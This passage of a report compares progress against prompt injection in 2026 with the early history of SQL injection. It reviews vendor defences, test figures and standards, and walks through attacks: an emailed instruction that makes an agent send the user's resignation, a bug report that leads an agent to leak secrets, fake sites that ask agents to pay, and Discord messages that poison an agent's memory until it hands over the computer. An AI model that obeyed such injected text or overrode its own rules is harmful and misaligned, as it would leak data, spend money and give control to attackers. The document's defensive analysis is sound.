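CaMeL and FIDES began as research, and they can protect the public only if companies build similar defences into products. Progress against prompt injection can be measured with the same four dates used to measure the web's progress against SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

| Stage | Prompt injection by December 2026 |
|---|---|
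| Public description | September 2022, and 2023 for the indirect form |
| Sound remedy | From 2025, but only for agents whose actions ordinary code can check |
| Remedy by default | Not yet |
| Flaw rare | Not yet |

The date when a sound remedy became available is the most debatable, because prepared statements add almost no work for programmers, whereas agents protected by CaMeL or FIDES complete fewer tasks.

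Large companies no longer promise a complete fix. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that a company cannot solve the problem once and move on.

Any agent that reads untrusted text and can act on it is still vulnerable to some degree, even if successful attacks are uncommon. The CVE catalogue records only specific faults. Damianakis and Psounis list one that leaked data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the user, and another that let attackers run code through GitHub Copilot. Behaviour that a company considers intended, like that of ServiceNow's agents, may never get an entry.

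### What companies turn on by default

In July 2025, Microsoft divided its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The probabilistic defences include spotlighting, carefully written system prompts and Prompt Shields, a detector trained on known attacks.

The deterministic defences limit what a successful injection can do. After Johann Rehberger reported that images could leak data, Microsoft used ordinary code to block that route and certain untrusted links. Customers can also restrict which files Copilot may use, but they have to set up the finer restrictions themselves. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but only the user can send it. Microsoft wrote that it prefers deterministic defences where possible and does not count on blocking every injection.

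OpenAI's default protection for the agent in its Atlas browser relied more on training. In 2025 the company trained a language model to find attacks. The model could test an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and improve the attack before submitting it. In one attack it found, a malicious email in the user's inbox contains instructions to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the resignation. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

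*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional setting that gives firmer protection by disabling or limiting features an attacker could use to send data out. For example, it restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI released the setting to some business and education plans in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June, but says most users don't need it.

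Lockdown Mode does not stop prompt injections from reaching ChatGPT. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes OpenAI's warning that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong. Willison still welcomes Lockdown Mode because it blocks the last step of a data theft. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the developer has to grant network access, and that setting is labelled "Elevated Risk".

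According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company's browser agent no longer needs the user's approval for every action. Instead, a classifier model compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Users can switch back to manual approval. Anthropic also trains the agent against known attacks and uses probes, which scan web content for injections and warn the agent. The classifier is separate from the agent, but unlike a fixed rule in Progent, it makes a judgement that an attacker might influence.

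Anthropic's test results depend on which attacks are used. On an older set, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without the probes and classifier. On a stronger set from professional testers, 3.8% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded, compared with 17.6% for Opus 4.5. With both safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in cases Anthropic considered low-severity. Anthropic does not say whether the testers could adapt their attacks to the new classifier, so the evaluation may be static.

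The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks in a test by Gray Swan had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's later figures also show incomplete protection against indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the remaining indirect attacks succeeded, about one in 35 got through.

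| Product | Defence | What makes the decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Blocks on leaks through images and certain links | Ordinary code | Built in |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Training against automated attacks | A model | Default |
| ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode | Ordinary code | Optional |
| Claude in Chrome | Training, probes and action classifier | Models | Default |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | FIDES | Ordinary code | Experimental, optional |
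| GitHub Copilot CLI | Labels on data | Ordinary code | Experimental, optional |

Code outside the model also has bugs. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude's Chrome extension. The extension starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real. Another extension could fake the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's email. Manifold rated the flaw more serious for users who let Claude act without asking, because Claude would then read the email silently.

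### FIDES in Microsoft's tools

Microsoft has taken FIDES furthest towards a product. In May 2026 it added the system to its Agent Framework, which programmers use to build agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that most agents in use rely on a warning in the system prompt or a handwritten list of what to allow. It gives the example of an agent that sorts a software project's bug reports:

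1. An attacker files a public report containing an instruction to read the project's secret settings and post them as a comment.
2. The agent reads the report, which carries the labels "untrusted" and "public".
3. If the instruction fools the model, the agent reads the settings file. FIDES allows this but labels the contents "private".
4. The agent tries to post the comment. The rule for comments accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the call or asks a person to decide.

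If the attacker's instruction had been to change a file, FIDES would have blocked the change because the agent had read untrusted text. The model does not need to recognise the attack in either case. Turning FIDES on also enables, by default, a version of the two-model design, in which the main model never sees the report's text.

But developers have to turn FIDES on. Microsoft has also asked them whether it should stop trusting tools that they forget to label.

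GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has a similar feature. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, users must switch it on with the `FIDES_IFC` setting, and it covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server. That server can label files and bug reports from public projects as untrusted and those from private projects as trusted.

This last choice is similar to the guest-book programmer's decision to trust the site's database. If an employee copies a customer's bug report into a private project, the customer's words become trusted text.

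In a July 2026 list of Microsoft's agent security features, Mhungu (2026, *Data Security & AI Report*) put information-flow control under "Neither product nor preview". Microsoft's article mentions one other use of information-flow control, in GitHub's agentic workflows, which label data in a similar way.

Google's Chrome has a default protection that Google says was partly inspired by the two-model design and CaMeL. Google said in December 2025 that a second model checks each action Chrome's agent plans, and receives a description of the action but not the web page's text. Unlike in CaMeL, the model that plans the actions still reads the page, and the check relies on another model's judgement.

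No widely used agent appears to have the full protection of CaMeL or FIDES by default. The nearest equivalents are experimental features for programmers and measures that partly limit particular leaks.

### Guidance that binds nobody

The most specific official advice still comes from David C of the NCSC, who recommends that an agent's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is reading. Browser agents such as Claude in Chrome do not follow this rule, because they read strangers' pages while logged in to the user's accounts. FIDES comes closer by blocking changes to files after the agent has read an untrusted report.

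David C also advises organisations to teach developers about prompt injection and to tell the people responsible for risk that no product can remove it. These steps follow TS 104 223, the European standards body ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list of risks for language-model applications since 2023. The 2026 edition of its separate list for agents ranks hijacking of an agent's goals first and includes memory poisoning as a separate risk. The US standards institute NIST also classifies attacks on AI systems, and its AI centre, CAISI, published the advice on adaptive testing described earlier. Damianakis and Psounis found that the NIST and OWASP classifications agree on little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. A company comparing its defences against several lists has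 to translate between them.

None of these documents is binding by itself. An ETSI standard becomes compulsory only if a law or contract requires it, and the others are advice. Data protection law in the UK and the EU requires companies to secure personal data appropriately, but it does not prescribe a defence against prompt injection.

### Attacks in 2026

Prompt injections do appear on the public web, but most are crude. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for thousands of phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The search would have missed injections with unusual wording.

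Site operators had written 81% of these injections for their own pages. Some of the injections the researchers collected were meant to keep AI programs away from a site's content or expose them as bots, and the most common one was an instruction to return random numbers. Only 220 were in comments and other posts by users, which is where a guest-book attack would appear. The researchers also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections. The models followed at most 8% of the instructions when they received plain text, and about 1% or less when the page's structure was preserved.

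Google's own scan, published in April 2026, had similar results. Most matches were harmless, including many in articles about prompt injection. Google saw a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files, but considered the deletion attempts unlikely to work. It reported a 32% rise in malicious injections over three months but gave no counts, so the rise may represent few pages. The archive it scanned leaves out most social media, private email and company records, where second-order attacks could be more useful to attackers.

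By July 2026, criminals were combining injections with ordinary fraud. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In the first, a website posing as software documentation contained instructions, hidden from human readers, for agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence with a card or cryptocurrency. In the second, a fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden instructions to rank it as the official site.

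Zscaler tested both sites on an agent running 26 different models. Four made the payment, in a test with no real money and no spending limit. Two accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine in some conditions, but none did when they could compare it with the real one. This comparison worked without any model having to spot the injection.

These results come from Zscaler's own laboratory, although the company calls them "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site requested, so they are not evidence that an agent had paid. Zscaler sells protection against such sites, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as serious. Its description of the sites is still useful evidence that someone was trying to get agents to pay.

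Check Point, another seller of security products, counts detections across its customers' AI traffic. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Long prompts often contain web pages or documents, so the rise is consistent with more indirect injection.

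However, a detection may be a false alarm, or the model may have ignored the instruction. Agents also read more outside text over the same period, and longer text gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. The increase in detections is a reason to watch the trend, but it is weak evidence of how many people were harmed.

The clearest real-world use of stored prompt injection came from ordinary businesses. Check Point cites Microsoft's discovery of 50 cases in which 31 companies hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. One click could make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source, which might affect the assistant's recommendations in later sessions. The companies did this to attract customers, but criminals could use the same method.

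Check Point's own researchers demonstrated a more harmful version. A user with no special privileges sent a series of ordinary messages on the chat service Discord that filled an OpenClaw agent's memory with notes. The agent came to rank that user's requests above its own rules and ran a fake system update that gave the user control of the computer. It had refused the same command before its memory contained the notes, so a test of the command alone would have missed the danger.

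### SQL injection in 2002 and prompt injection in 2026

About four years after each became public, the two problems compare as follows.

| | SQL injection, 2002 | Prompt injection, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Detailed papers, but advice that often put filtering first | Top of OWASP's list, with public warnings from large AI companies |
| Remedy | Prepared statements in ODBC and JDBC, but not yet in MySQL | CaMeL and similar designs, for some agents and at some cost |
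| Deployment | Automatic escaping of web requests in PHP | Training and detectors by default, with most firm limits optional |
| Attackers | Many vulnerable sites, but no reliable count of attacks | Crude injections on the web, small frauds and marketing |

Knowledge of prompt injection has spread further than knowledge of SQL injection had in its early years. In 1998 Microsoft reportedly said that piggybacked SQL commands were not a problem, and in 2002 Anley still ranked parameterised queries below input filtering as a defence. By 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published accounts of prompt injection and their defences against it, and some had paid for attacks on their own products.

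The remedy for prompt injection is less advanced than the remedy for SQL injection was in 2002. A Java programmer then could stop SQL injection completely in a given query with an existing feature. A programmer building a general-purpose agent in 2026 has no equivalent and must either accept some risk or restrict what the agent can do. The main obstacle in 2002 was getting people to use the remedy, and in 2026 the restrictions it places on agents are a main obstacle too.

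SQL injection and prompt injection defences look more alike in how they have been deployed. PHP's magic quotes protected beginners from simple SQL injection without their knowledge, but did nothing about text from the database. Model training and injection detectors likewise protect users who have never heard of prompt injection, but fail against some attacks. Unlike magic quotes, they also apply to stored text when the agent reads it, although a model may give too much weight to its own memory.

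Attacker activity is the hardest part to compare, because nobody seems to have counted SQL injection attacks in 2002. Reports of new SQL injection flaws did not begin to rise steeply until 2004, so a low level of attacks in 2002 would have been a poor guide to 2004. The modest attacks of 2026 are equally weak evidence about 2028. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools for these attacks.

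Comparing the two problems by age can also mislead, because AI products have spread much faster than database-driven websites did. David C dates the peak of SQL injection attacks to around 2010, when databases had become central to many sites. Check Point reports that the average organisation uses ten AI applications a month, many without formal approval. Prompt injection may therefore have reached in four years a level of exposure that took SQL injection much longer.

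Defences can spread faster too. OpenAI gave every Atlas user a newly trained agent in one update, while some web servers were still running a 2010 version of PHP in 2025. But such fast updates are mainly possible for products that one company runs for everyone. A business that builds its own agent with Microsoft's framework still has to turn on FIDES, label its data and write its rules, much as owners of old websites had to rewrite their queries.

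Among agents with powerful tools, the share whose limits are enforced by ordinary code would be a better comparison than age, but no public survey seems to measure it. HTTP Archive can count Content Security Policies because websites send them to every visitor, but an agent's rules are usually visible only to the company that runs it.
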